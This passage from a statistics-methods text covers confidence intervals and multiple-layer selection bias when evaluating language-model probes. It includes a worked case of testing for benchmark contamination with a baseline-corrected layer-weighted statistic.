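Grouping affects these intervals too. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families of related proteins instead of individual proteins, which roughly doubled the width of their intervals. Yen resampled by the person each biography described, but this barely changed the intervals because few people contributed more than one positive claim.

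An interval around a probe's AUROC doesn't replace a comparison with a suitable null. Yen's interval for the transferred probe at layer 28 ran from 0.96 to 0.99, which is narrow and far above 0.5. It shows how precisely Yen measured that probe on claims of this kind, but not how many other directions would have scored nearly as high.

### One summary for all layers

A researcher can avoid selection bias by choosing a single summary of the layer curve before seeing it, such as the average AUROC over all layers or over the middle third. One p-value is then enough, because no layer is picked for its score. If the errors of 32 layers have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the average has a standard error about 5% smaller than a single layer's.

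Averaging AUROC across layers can hide a signal that only a few layers contain. The average also describes the model rather than any probe that someone could use as a monitor. The layers to average have to be fixed in advance, because choosing the middle third after noticing that the curve peaks there is another way of selecting layers using the evaluation data.

Braun used a summary of this kind to detect benchmark contamination. The probes tried to distinguish suspect questions from similar questions that the model hadn't seen. Braun combined the probes' accuracies $\text{acc}_l$ into

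$$T = \sum_l w_l\,\text{acc}_l, \qquad \sum_l w_l = 0,$$

with weights that rise with depth. Adding the same amount to every layer's accuracy doesn't change $T$, so a difference in wording that is equally easy to detect at every layer cancels out.

Differences in wording are easier to detect in some layers than in others, however. In one simulation where they became easier to detect in deeper layers, the test flagged 72% of clean cases as contaminated. Braun therefore subtracted a baseline, computed in the same way from two groups of questions that the model hadn't seen.

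This created a new source of error. Braun ran four tests on models with benchmark questions deliberately inserted into their training text, and one gave $p$ = 0.0075. The model in that test had been trained on each question 7 times, but neither test of the model trained on each question 50 times was significant. When Braun recomputed the baseline from eight different random splits, it varied more than the null distribution did. Including this variation raised $p$ to 0.0745, and Braun did not claim to have detected contamination.
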